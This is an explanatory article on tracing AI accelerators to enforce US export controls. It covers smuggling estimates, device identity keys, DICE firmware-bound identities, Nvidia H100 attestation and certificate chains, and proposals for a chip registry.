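# Device identity keys and registries for tracing AI chips

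## What would a passport system for AI chips do?

A passport system for AI chips would track AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, after their maker has sold them. It would combine a secret key inside each chip, signed statements showing that the chip holds that key, and a registry recording who may hold each chip and where. It is meant to expose diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a place or holder that its export terms forbid. American think tanks and lawmakers have proposed such checks because the United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips to China, and chips are hard to follow once they leave the country.

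### From the designer to the last buyer

Nvidia, whose products are involved in nearly all the reported smuggling, designs its chips, but a foundry (a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC) makes the silicon. Nvidia then sells the chips to computer companies, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described this sequence to a Senate committee in December 2026, according to Business Today. Distributors and resellers often stand between the server maker and the data centre, and the data centre's owner may later resell the machines.

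Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules, but Huang told the senators that it sees very little of what happens further down the chain. He attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026) and spoke of "sources of leakages" along the way (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). Eighteen months earlier, he had said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). He could have said this in good faith and still been wrong, since Nvidia had so little information about what happened to its chips after the first sale.

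The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, loses track of chips once they are abroad. Neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way to know who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS later proposed, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), that exporters and owners notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which suggests that BIS routinely learns little of this.

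Inspections fill only part of the gap, because an inspector sees one site on one day. Huang also testified that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. One smuggler kept his chips installed in a Malaysian data centre until the inspectors had gone, then shipped them to China. A matching serial number doesn't prove much either. *Written Testimony*, by the policy analyst Gregory Allen to the House science committee, cites an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

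### Licences, end users and diversion

An export control is a rule against sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. Each licence covers particular goods for a particular buyer and end user, the party that will use them. The United States first imposed such controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later it tightened them and required licences for exports to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China.

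Exporters must also check their buyers against the Entity List, the BIS list of blacklisted organisations. This check is weak because, as CNAS noted in its 2024 paper, anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does and add it to the list. Smuggling therefore tends to begin with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, followed by an illegal resale that no American official sees.

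The rules no longer flatly ban chip exports to China. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences case by case for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that this change could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be there legally, and an investigator has to know which H200 it is and what its licence allowed before calling it diverted.

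### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published figures come from models that extrapolate from known cases. CNAS offered an early guess in 2023, and its 2025 paper gave an estimate for 2024. The newest full estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Its headline figure is in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

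| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2023 | hundreds of chips | up to the low thousands |
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 chips | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

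CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation for 2024, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. It modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send a portion to China.

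Epoch estimated the total in two ways, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the export estimate, it added up public allegations, which came to roughly 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the sum for false or overstated claims and raised it for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the Chinese estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one handles and added an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 660,000 is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

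These numbers are uncertain and depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch assumed that a quarter of diversion is detected, with anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged computing power, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The rough agreement between the published estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch used CNAS's assumptions about vendors in its own model of the Chinese market.

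Other evidence also points to smuggling but doesn't establish how much. A September 2026 comparison of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs offices also classify goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual cases and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese procurement records, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in three years of Asian trade data. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low. Documented chips number in the dozens and modelled estimates in the hundreds of thousands because there is no record of where chips go.

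Even so, the totals are large enough to matter. Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power for AI. The share would be just under a quarter if China's total were the 2.8 million H100-equivalents given in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. That total also includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries.

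### The key, the attestation and the registry

A state issues a passport and keeps a record of it, the traveller carries it, and a border officer examines it. For a chip, the maker acts as the issuing state. The passport is a device identity key, a private key unique to one chip, which the maker creates or stores in the chip at manufacture and which should never leave it. To examine the passport, someone checks an attestation, a statement the chip signs about its identity and the software it runs. The registry replaces the state's records and would list the chip, its holder, its permitted location and the licence that covers it.

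Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. A cryptographic key is harder to copy because the chip can show that it holds the key without revealing it.

The first is a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The holder can use the private key to put a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot produce one. A toy version of RSA, a scheme from the 1970s, shows how this works. In this example, a chip's public key is the pair (33, 3) and its private key is 7. The checker sends the chip the number 2. The chip computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 29. The checker computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, the number it sent, so whoever answered must have had the private key. Numbers this small provide no security, because anyone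 can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key from there. Real RSA keys contain numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor those on existing computers. Many chips use other mathematics, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks.

The number 2 in this example was the challenge, or nonce, a fresh random number that the device must sign so that nobody can record an old answer and replay it. In practice, the challenge is so long that it will never come up twice.

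A hash is a short, fixed-length digest of a piece of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the letters "abc" into a string of 64 characters that begins ba7816bf. Changing one letter produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same string. A chip can therefore sign a hash of its software instead of the software itself, and the checker will still notice any alteration.

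The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given thing. The maker might sign the sentence "this public key belongs to the H100 with serial number 1234". A checker that trusts the maker's public key can then recognise a chip it has never dealt with before. Similar technology is already in common use. CNAS's 2024 paper pointed to the security hardware in iPhones, which blocks unauthorised applications, and to the trusted platform module, a small security component that many video games use to prevent cheating.

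A passport system would help an enforcement agency decide which chips abroad to investigate first. BIS currently "has no idea", Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Checking the chips' locations would separate those that smugglers have very likely not touched from those that deserve a closer look. This would be valuable because BIS has so little money for enforcement. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers probably made more than twice the annual BIS enforcement budget from just three reported cases. When a chip does turn up in the wrong place, investigators could look up its identity in the registry and start with the last buyer on record.

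The comparison with passports fails at the border. An officer can turn back a traveller who has no papers, but a chip can sign a challenge only when it has power, and the response reaches the checker only over a network. Servers in a crate on a ship have neither, so their chips can't be checked in transit, which is when smugglers move them. Nor can they be checked while the new owner leaves them in the box or runs them on an isolated network. A chip that fails to report may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in a warehouse in Johor awaiting a power transformer. To cover the journey, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposed certified distributors, preapproved carriers tagged at the point of sale, and digital waybills. These measures track the shipment, so they work whether or not the chips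 have power.

### Which chip, where, whose, and for whom

A valid signature shows that a particular key took part in an exchange. Any further conclusion depends on an identity binding, which is a link between the key and the thing it is supposed to identify. Each of these bindings can fail independently, but discussions of chip tracking often treat these separate facts as one.

Attestation is most directly useful for identifying a chip, but the identification is only as reliable as the link between the chip and its key. Nvidia's secret key is on the chip and is small and hard to remove, according to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), although a motivated smuggler with specialised tools might still try to remove it.

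Finding out where a chip is requires a separate location check, because the key contains no information about place. The check measures how long servers at known sites wait for the chip's signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Fist expected such checks to identify only the country a chip is in.

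*Who holds it?* Only the registry can show a change of ownership, and only if somebody reports it. If someone buys the shell company that owns a server in Singapore, the chip, its key and its location all stay the same, so neither the signature nor the timing reveals the sale.

*Who uses it?* A data centre can rent out its chips to customers anywhere in the world. Epoch AI left this remote access out of its estimate, noting that it is separate from smuggling and that US rules generally permit it for Chinese customers, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. A chip in Malaysia can have a genuine key, be at its registered address and belong to its registered owner while being used full-time on a model for a company in Beijing.

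## How does a chip prove which chip it is?

Someone who wants to know which GPU is in a server can read the serial number printed on it, get its number from the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the GPU), or send the GPU a challenge to sign. Only the signature is hard to fake. Smugglers have copied printed numbers, and the driver's number is little more reliable when the chip's owner is the suspect, because the owner controls the server and can install an altered driver that reports any number. The signed answer also passes through the driver, which can delay or discard it but can't forge it because the driver never has the private key.

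Nvidia introduced this ability with the H100 for confidential computing, which lets a customer run work on a rented GPU without letting the cloud provider read the data. The customer's software has to check that the GPU is genuine before sending it anything. A passport system would use the same check for export control.

### A secret for every chip

The factory gives each chip a unique secret. It can write the secret into fuses, tiny links in the silicon that a pulse of current permanently alters. Nvidia burns a private identity key into the fuses of every H100 and keeps the matching public key so that it can issue a certificate for the device.

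In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together what happens to that key afterwards. Nvidia publishes few details, so they compared its patents with messages they intercepted between the driver and an H100. Their evidence suggests that only SEC2, a small processor inside the GPU, can read the key. They could not confirm this directly, and a 2023 talk at Nvidia's developer conference attributed attestation to a different processor. Both processors are inside the GPU's protected boundary, so the difference matters little to an outside verifier.

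A chip can also derive its secret from the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. A circuit called a physical unclonable function converts some of these differences into a number that is the same every time the chip starts but differs from chip to chip.

Where the secret comes from determines who else might have a copy. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of design rules for device makers, allows several arrangements. The maker can generate the secret outside the chip, inject it and destroy the original, but buyers then have to trust that the original was destroyed. Alternatively, the chip can combine at least 256 random bits of its own with at least 256 bits from the factory, and neither part alone is enough to reconstruct the secret.

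In a variant of this second arrangement, the chip carries no certificate. The maker keeps a hash of every chip's public key in a secure database, and a certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates) creates one for any key the maker recognises. Google points out that giving the authority the whole list would reveal how many devices exist. A firm that keeps its sales figures secret may dislike this, but a registry of AI chips would need a complete list.

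The H100's key pair uses elliptic-curve cryptography with 384-bit numbers instead of RSA. The private key is a whole number of up to 116 digits. The public key is a point on a fixed curve. A computer finds that point by adding an agreed starting point to itself the number of times given by the private key. Shortcuts make this quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from the public key.

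### Why changed firmware changes the identity

A permanent key identifies the silicon but not the software running on it. Every chip starts by running firmware, the low-level software that sets up the hardware, and someone who replaced the firmware might get a genuine chip to sign false statements. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard method of making a chip's keys depend on its firmware as well. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a specification from an industry standards body, gives this formula:

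CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

UDS, the unique device secret, is the secret from the factory. FMC, the first measured code, is the firmware that runs immediately after DICE, and H(FMC) is its hash. HMAC is a standard function that hashes a message with a secret key so that nobody can work out the key from the result. The output is the CDI, or compound device identifier, a new secret from which the chip can derive a key pair. The specification also permits a plain hash of the two values joined together, but notes that HMAC protects the device secret better.

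A toy version replaces HMAC with multiplication. Suppose a chip's secret is 58 and its firmware hashes to 41. The chip computes 58 × 41 = 2,378, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 55, as its CDI. If someone alters the firmware and the hash becomes 42, the CDI becomes 12. Another chip, with the secret 59 and the original firmware, gets 96. With multiplication, anyone who learned the CDI and the firmware hash could calculate the secret, which HMAC prevents.

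After a reset, DICE hashes the firmware before running any of it and computes the CDI. It starts the firmware and passes it the CDI only after blocking access to the device secret and erasing any traces of the secret from memory. Malicious firmware therefore receives a different CDI, and it can't compute the old one because it can't access the device secret. If it signs a challenge with a key derived from its own CDI, the signature won't match the certificate for the original firmware's key, so the verifier won't recognize the identity even though the silicon is the same.

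DICE does not measure itself, so if a maker can update it, the result is only as trustworthy as the update process. The Trusted Computing Group also warns that if authorised firmware leaks its CDI, an attacker may be able to impersonate the device.

Legitimate security updates change the CDI just as malware does, so every patched chip would look like a new one in a registry. Google's profile avoids this with two key pairs. The chip derives the first directly from the device secret, so it never changes, and an outside authority certifies its public key during manufacture. The chip derives the second from the CDI. At each start, the chip uses the permanent private key to sign a certificate for the current CDI key, then destroys its working copy of that private key before the firmware runs. A verifier that follows the certificates upward therefore reaches the same permanent key whatever the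 firmware version.

The H100 follows the same pattern, and its permanent key is the fused device identity key. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and that the device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A registry should list the device identity key, because an entry for the attestation key could go out of date with the next firmware update.

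### From the chip up to Nvidia's root

Chip makers use a chain of certificates. The top-level key certifies a few intermediate keys, and these certify the keys below them, down to the individual device. If Nvidia signed every chip's certificate with its top-level key, that key would be in constant use on production lines, and a single theft would discredit every chip the company had made. Gu and colleagues extracted the H100's chain and found five certificates.

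| Certificate | Key it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's top-level key | its own stored copy |
| Model | the authority for a GPU model | the driver |
| Provisioner | the authority that certifies individual GPUs | the driver |
| Device identity | the permanent key of one GPU | the GPU |
| Attestation | the key derived from that GPU's current firmware | the GPU |

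The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own. Otherwise, an altered driver could present a forged root and a chain of forged certificates whose signatures would all verify, even though Nvidia had issued none of them.

Nvidia describes the intermediate levels more fully for the security chip in its switch trays, the units that house the network switches. It keeps that chip's second-level key at its headquarters, while each manufacturing facility has third-level keys that certify devices directly (Nvidia, 2026). If the H100's provisioner certificates work the same way, the chain also shows which facility certified a given GPU. Someone who stole a facility's key could certify fake devices. Nvidia could revoke that facility's branch and leave the others valid, but this would also invalidate the certificates of genuine chips certified there.

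A device can also add certificates to the end of its own chain. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory writes the fourth certificate of a BlueField-3 network processor into write-protected memory, and the device makes a fifth and a sixth at start-up. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. Comparing two chains from the same device therefore shows which layer has changed.

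### One exchange with a challenge

The toy chip's public key is (33, 3) and its private key is 7. Suppose a smuggler recorded the check in which the verifier sent 2 and the chip answered 29, then sold the chip and kept the recording. At the next check the verifier sends 5. The chip would have computed 5⁷ = 78,125, divided by 33 and returned the remainder, 14. The verifier would then have computed 14³ = 2,744, divided by 33 and got a remainder of 5, the number it sent. The smuggler no longer has the chip and sends the recorded answer, 29. The verifier computes 29³, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2 instead of 5, so the check fails.

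With 33 possible challenges, a smuggler could record every answer before selling the chip. Nvidia's challenges are 32 bytes long, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible challenges, far too many to record.

In a server, the messages between the driver and the GPU follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a device. Because the standard is shared, the same verifier can check devices from different makers. The GET_CERTIFICATE command, for example, makes a device return its certificate chain. On the H100, the driver and the GPU also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt their later traffic. Nvidia uses SPDM in its network hardware too. The BlueField-3 stores Nvidia's certificate chain in one numbered slot and leaves others free for a customer's own certificates.

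SPDM covers only the short distance inside the server. A registry in another country would have to rely on software on that server to pass its challenge to the GPU and send back the result. Drawing on Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, a full check would run as follows:

1. The verifier generates a fresh challenge and sends it to the server.
2. The server's software collects the certificate chain from the GPU and the driver.
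3. The verifier substitutes its own root certificate, checks every signature in the chain, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The GPU produces a report that contains the challenge and measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the challenge it sent.
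6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia has published.

The server's owner can interrupt this exchange at any point. The cryptography stops the owner from forging a response but can't ensure that the chip sends one, and confidential computing doesn't require it to. Gu and colleagues say Nvidia's design leaves availability out of scope, since whoever controls the host machine can always cut off service. A customer who gets no valid report can withhold the data and go elsewhere, but an enforcement agency has to decide how to interpret a missing report.

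### Reference measurements and revocation

The H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A hash doesn't show whether the firmware is legitimate, so Nvidia publishes reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that list the acceptable hashes. The verifier needs one manifest for the driver and another for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored with the GPU. It uses the version numbers in the report to fetch the matching manifests, checks their signatures through a separate certificate chain, and compares their hashes with those in the report one by one. If any differs, it concludes that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

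A registry could identify a chip without this comparison, since the device identity key stays the same whatever the firmware. But the registry would then have no information about the software that handled the challenge, which matters when a scheme relies on the chip to do more than identify itself, such as answer a location check promptly.

Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate if it learns that someone has extracted the GPU's key, but the signature on the certificate remains mathematically valid. Verifiers therefore check each certificate with Nvidia through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to query a certificate's issuer, and receive the reply "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The query carries its own nonce so that a thief can't replay a "good" reply from before the revocation. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold, which produces a warning.

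An operator whose machines have no internet connection can run the checks locally, but Nvidia cautions that the revocation data may then be out of date. Revocation makes a chip fail attestation but doesn't switch it off, so it affects only people who request attestation.

### The token from Nvidia's service

Few organisations will want to run all these checks themselves. The Nvidia Attestation Suite includes a Remote Attestation Service that does it for them, alongside the services for reference manifests and revocation. A customer sends in the GPU's report and certificates and gets back a token, a short file of results that Nvidia's service has signed. The fields appear in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, and Intel (2026) has published a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, to which the H100 belongs. The main entries for one of those GPUs are these:

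| Field | What it records | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|---|
| hwmodel | hardware model | GB100 |
| ueid | identifier of the individual device | a 48-digit number |
| eat_nonce | the challenge | 64 hexadecimal characters |
| nonce match | whether the GPU's report contains that challenge | true |
| certificate status | validity and revocation of the GPU's chain | valid, "good" |
| fwid match | whether the firmware identity in the certificate agrees with the report | true |
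| measres | whether the measurements match Nvidia's references | success |
| secboot | whether secure boot is on | true |
| dbgstat | whether debugging functions are on | disabled |

The ueid is the most useful field for tracing. The sample covers two GPUs of the same model in one request, with the same challenge and firmware versions but different ueids. The fields don't include a printed serial number, an owner or a location, so somebody has to record separately which ueid belongs to which serial number on an invoice.

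In the sample, the certificates for the reference manifests expire in late 2027, but the GPU's own certificate chain has an expiry date of 31 December 9999, which in effect means never. A chip's identity therefore won't lapse because its owner fails to renew it, and Nvidia has to revoke a certificate if it wants to withdraw trust from a GPU.

The chip signs the report, but Nvidia's service signs the token, so whoever accepts the token relies on Nvidia to have done the checks honestly and correctly. Intel also depends on Nvidia to verify GPUs. Its Trust Authority service verifies the server's Intel processor itself, but it forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and puts the resulting token inside its own. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU report, which still needs Nvidia's reference values and revocation data.

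A failure on Nvidia's side can look like a failure of the chip. Intel warns that it returns no token when Nvidia's service is unavailable, and that the challenge can expire during a long delay. It advises customers to build in retries, and a registry would also have to retry before counting a chip as missing. Each request to Intel covers at most eight GPUs, so checking every GPU at a site with 100,000 would take at least 12,500 requests.

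### A root of trust on the chip or beside it

All these signatures depend on the root of trust, the small, fixed part of a device that protects its keys. The H100's root of trust is on the die, the same piece of silicon that does the computing, so the identity key stays with the GPU even if someone moves the GPU to a different server.

A maker can also put the root of trust in a separate chip on the same board. Some H100 systems have both an on-die root of trust and a separate one, a Microchip controller that checks the GPU's first firmware before the GPU checks it too. Nvidia's separate roots of trust have their own DICE certificate chains, which lead back to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else (Nvidia, 2025). An operator can fetch these chains through the system's management interfaces.

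A separate security chip is less reliable for tracing a GPU than a key built into the GPU itself. The separate chip's key proves that the separate chip is present, but it is evidence of the GPU's presence only while the two stay together. Someone who moved the GPU to another board would leave that identity behind. The security chip in a switch tray has the same limitation, since it identifies the tray and not the GPUs connected to it.

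An on-die key avoids this problem, but Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package and probing the connections inside. The H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, a government security validation, at Level 2 of four, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain the validation. For physical security, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible evidence, which is of little use to a verifier who can't inspect the chip in person.

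Other makers can add an on-die root of trust by using Caliptra, an open design published by the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware. Caliptra records measurements of the code a chip starts with and reports them in signed attestations rooted in a secret unique to each chip. Its fuses hold an obscured 512-bit seed for that secret and 256 bits of "field entropy", randomness that the buyer can add.

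The field entropy lets the buyer create an identity of its own for the chip. According to the Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, an operator can program the field entropy when the chip arrives and then certify a second key that depends on both it and the factory secret. An attacker who extracted the factory secret in the supply chain couldn't imitate this second key. A registry could also use the key to show that a particular operator had held the chip, which the maker's key alone can't show.

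### Which accelerators have a signed identity

Nvidia has added security features with each generation. The V100, from the Volta generation, could authenticate its own firmware. The next two generations, Turing and Ampere, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attacks that deliberately cause faults in the chip. Hopper introduced the on-die root of trust and measured start-up that the H100's attestation depends on.

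| Accelerators | Signed identity for each chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta (V100) and Turing | no equivalent to the H100's |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | limited at best |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B100, B200) | yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | planned, as of May 2026 |
| AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Intel Gaudi | unclear |

Ampere is a borderline case. Nvidia tried a partial form of confidential computing on it, and the token's documentation still describes the architecture check as a test for "either AMPERE or HOPPER". But the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass the same check, so that wording is out of date and is poor evidence of what an A100 can do today. An A100 also lacks the on-die root of trust that makes the H100's proof of identity convincing.

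Support for Blackwell extends beyond the largest chips to the Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Red Hat (2026), whose software runs on these systems, listed Rubin as the next generation. The H200, which the United States may now license for sale to China, is a Hopper chip and has the necessary key.

Much less is certain about other makers' chips. Intel's GPU attestation service covers Nvidia's GPUs, not Intel's own accelerators. AMD and Google co-founded Caliptra with Microsoft and Nvidia, but that doesn't establish which of their accelerators contain it. A registry can't use a chip's root of trust until the chip's maker issues certificates and runs a revocation service that outsiders can reach. A registry that opened today could rely on signed identities for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, but would probably have to use serial numbers for many of the others.

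A chip may also have a key but not be set up to use it. Nvidia lists three operating modes for the H100: confidential computing on, confidential computing off, and a partial mode for developers. The standard mode is "off", which leaves all the features specific to confidential computing inactive. Intel's C software for collecting the GPU's report also requires confidential computing to be on. An operator can switch it on with a command and a reset, but this slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU, which Nvidia measured at roughly 4 gigabytes a second with encryption. A rule that applied to every data centre would have to either impose this slowdown or get the chip to answer challenges in its standard mode.

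## What would a registry record, and who would keep it?

A GPU's key can show which chip answered a challenge, but Nvidia's attestation token doesn't include the chip's owner, site or licence. A registry would link that information to the key. Researchers have proposed chip registries since 2023, most of them based on the ID number a chip receives at manufacture. They disagree about what the records are for, who should report the information and who should keep it.

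### Proposals since 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a "chip owner directory" to enforce rules on AI training, not on exports. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each company's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. A company with a secret stockpile could defeat the sampling, so the directory has to start at the factory. Governments would count the chips there, follow them through packaging and delivery, and record each chip's final owner under its unique ID. If chips went missing on the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. An international consortium of governments would run the monitoring.

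*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) applied the idea to export controls. Sellers would register each sale of a controlled chip with BIS and report any later resale, loss or destruction, although they often have no way of learning about these. Three months later, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) gave a fuller version. It proposed that BIS pilot a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample of them. Exporters would get their licences by default, provided they reported, as they already do for certain high-performance computers. Fist and Grunewald estimated that the pilot would cost under $1 million and the full programme about $11 million a year, most of it for inspection staff.

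Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, proposes that BIS register chips at manufacture and require a report of every transfer. Registration looked easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so BIS would deal with two or three companies. Transfer reporting looked much harder to enforce. The United States makes American organisations report transfers of military goods, but it had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. BIS could try this by widening the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and by cutting off companies that refused, though Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

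The group also left security hardware out of its likely policy because it considered such features hard to implement and probably possible to bypass. Its registry would therefore consist of reports that could not be checked against data from the chip itself.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 governance mechanisms by technical readiness and placed chip registries in the "near-term" class, for mechanisms that need engineering work but no fundamental research. This is plausible, since a registry with a few million rows would be a fairly small database. But the rating covers only the technology, and the registry's accuracy would depend on whether resellers in third countries file reports.

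### The fields of an entry

Suppose that an American cloud company's Singapore subsidiary owns an H200 in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, which a local company operates. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of public key | 64 hexadecimal characters | maker |
| Serial number | as printed on the GPU | maker |
| Model | H200 | maker |
| Date of manufacture | 14 March 2026 | maker |
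| Licence | licence number, or the exemption that applies | exporter |
| Legal owner | Singapore subsidiary, with its American parent | owner |
| Operator | the Malaysian company | owner |
| Declared site | a data centre in Johor | operator |
| Status | installed | current holder |
| Last verified check | 2 December 2026, valid signature | verifier |

The registry needs to store only the hash of the chip's public key, because the chip sends the full key in its certificate at every check. The verifier hashes that key and looks up the result. The serial number is weaker evidence, but it is all a customs officer can look up when a GPU is unpowered.

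The owner field has to include the parent company. According to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. An entry with only the subsidiary's name and address would not show whether the sale needed a licence.

A registry would need separate fields for a chip's owner and its operator because the owner may never have physical access to the chip. Under the inspection scheme CNAS published, such an owner would have to arrange the inspection with whoever has access.

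A chip's licence can also become inadequate without the chip moving. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such customers. The licence field therefore has to state the permitted use as well as the destination, and the operator has to report when the use changes.

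Most of these values are claims by someone with an interest in them. For each one, the registry should record who reported it and when, and who confirmed it. It should also keep the old values when they change. An investigator who finds the H200 in Shenzhen will want to see every past owner, because an entry that shows only the latest one could hide the sale that diverted the chip.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

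A report is most useful when a second party with different interests has to confirm it. The table shows who those parties could be at each stage of a chip's life.

| Step | Who reports | Who confirms | False report to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | maker | foundry and packaging company | fewer chips registered than made |
| First sale | seller | buyer | an invented customer |
| Installation | operator | verifier, using the chip's signed answer and a location check | an absent or dummy chip listed as installed |
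| Resale | old owner | new owner | a front company named as the buyer |
| Repair | operator | repair centre | a sold chip listed as under repair |
| Loss | owner | carrier, insurer or police | a sold chip listed as stolen |
| Scrapping | owner | maker or recycler | a working chip listed as dead |

Nvidia would enrol each GPU in the registry when it tests the finished chip. Smugglers would most want chips that have no entry, so someone other than Nvidia also has to count the chips. Suppose a foundry sends a packaging company 100 wafers with 60 dies each, for a total of 6,000. The packaging company reports 1,500 rejects, and Nvidia signs for 4,400 GPUs. That leaves 100 dies unaccounted for, and under Shavit's rule the packaging company has to explain where they went.

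BIS already has some legal power at this stage. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies that transfer certain advanced chips, unless BIS recognises the chip's designer as "approved" or "authorized". The January 2026 rule requires third-party testing in the United States before chips are exported to China, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The testing laboratory could also challenge each GPU and confirm that its key matched its registry entry.

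Chips sold before the registry opened would be harder to record. Nvidia keeps the public key of every H100, so it could create entries for all of them without examining the chips again, but it couldn't fill in their current owners and sites. Until the owners supplied those details, an investigator couldn't tell a smuggled H100 from one whose honest owner hadn't registered yet.

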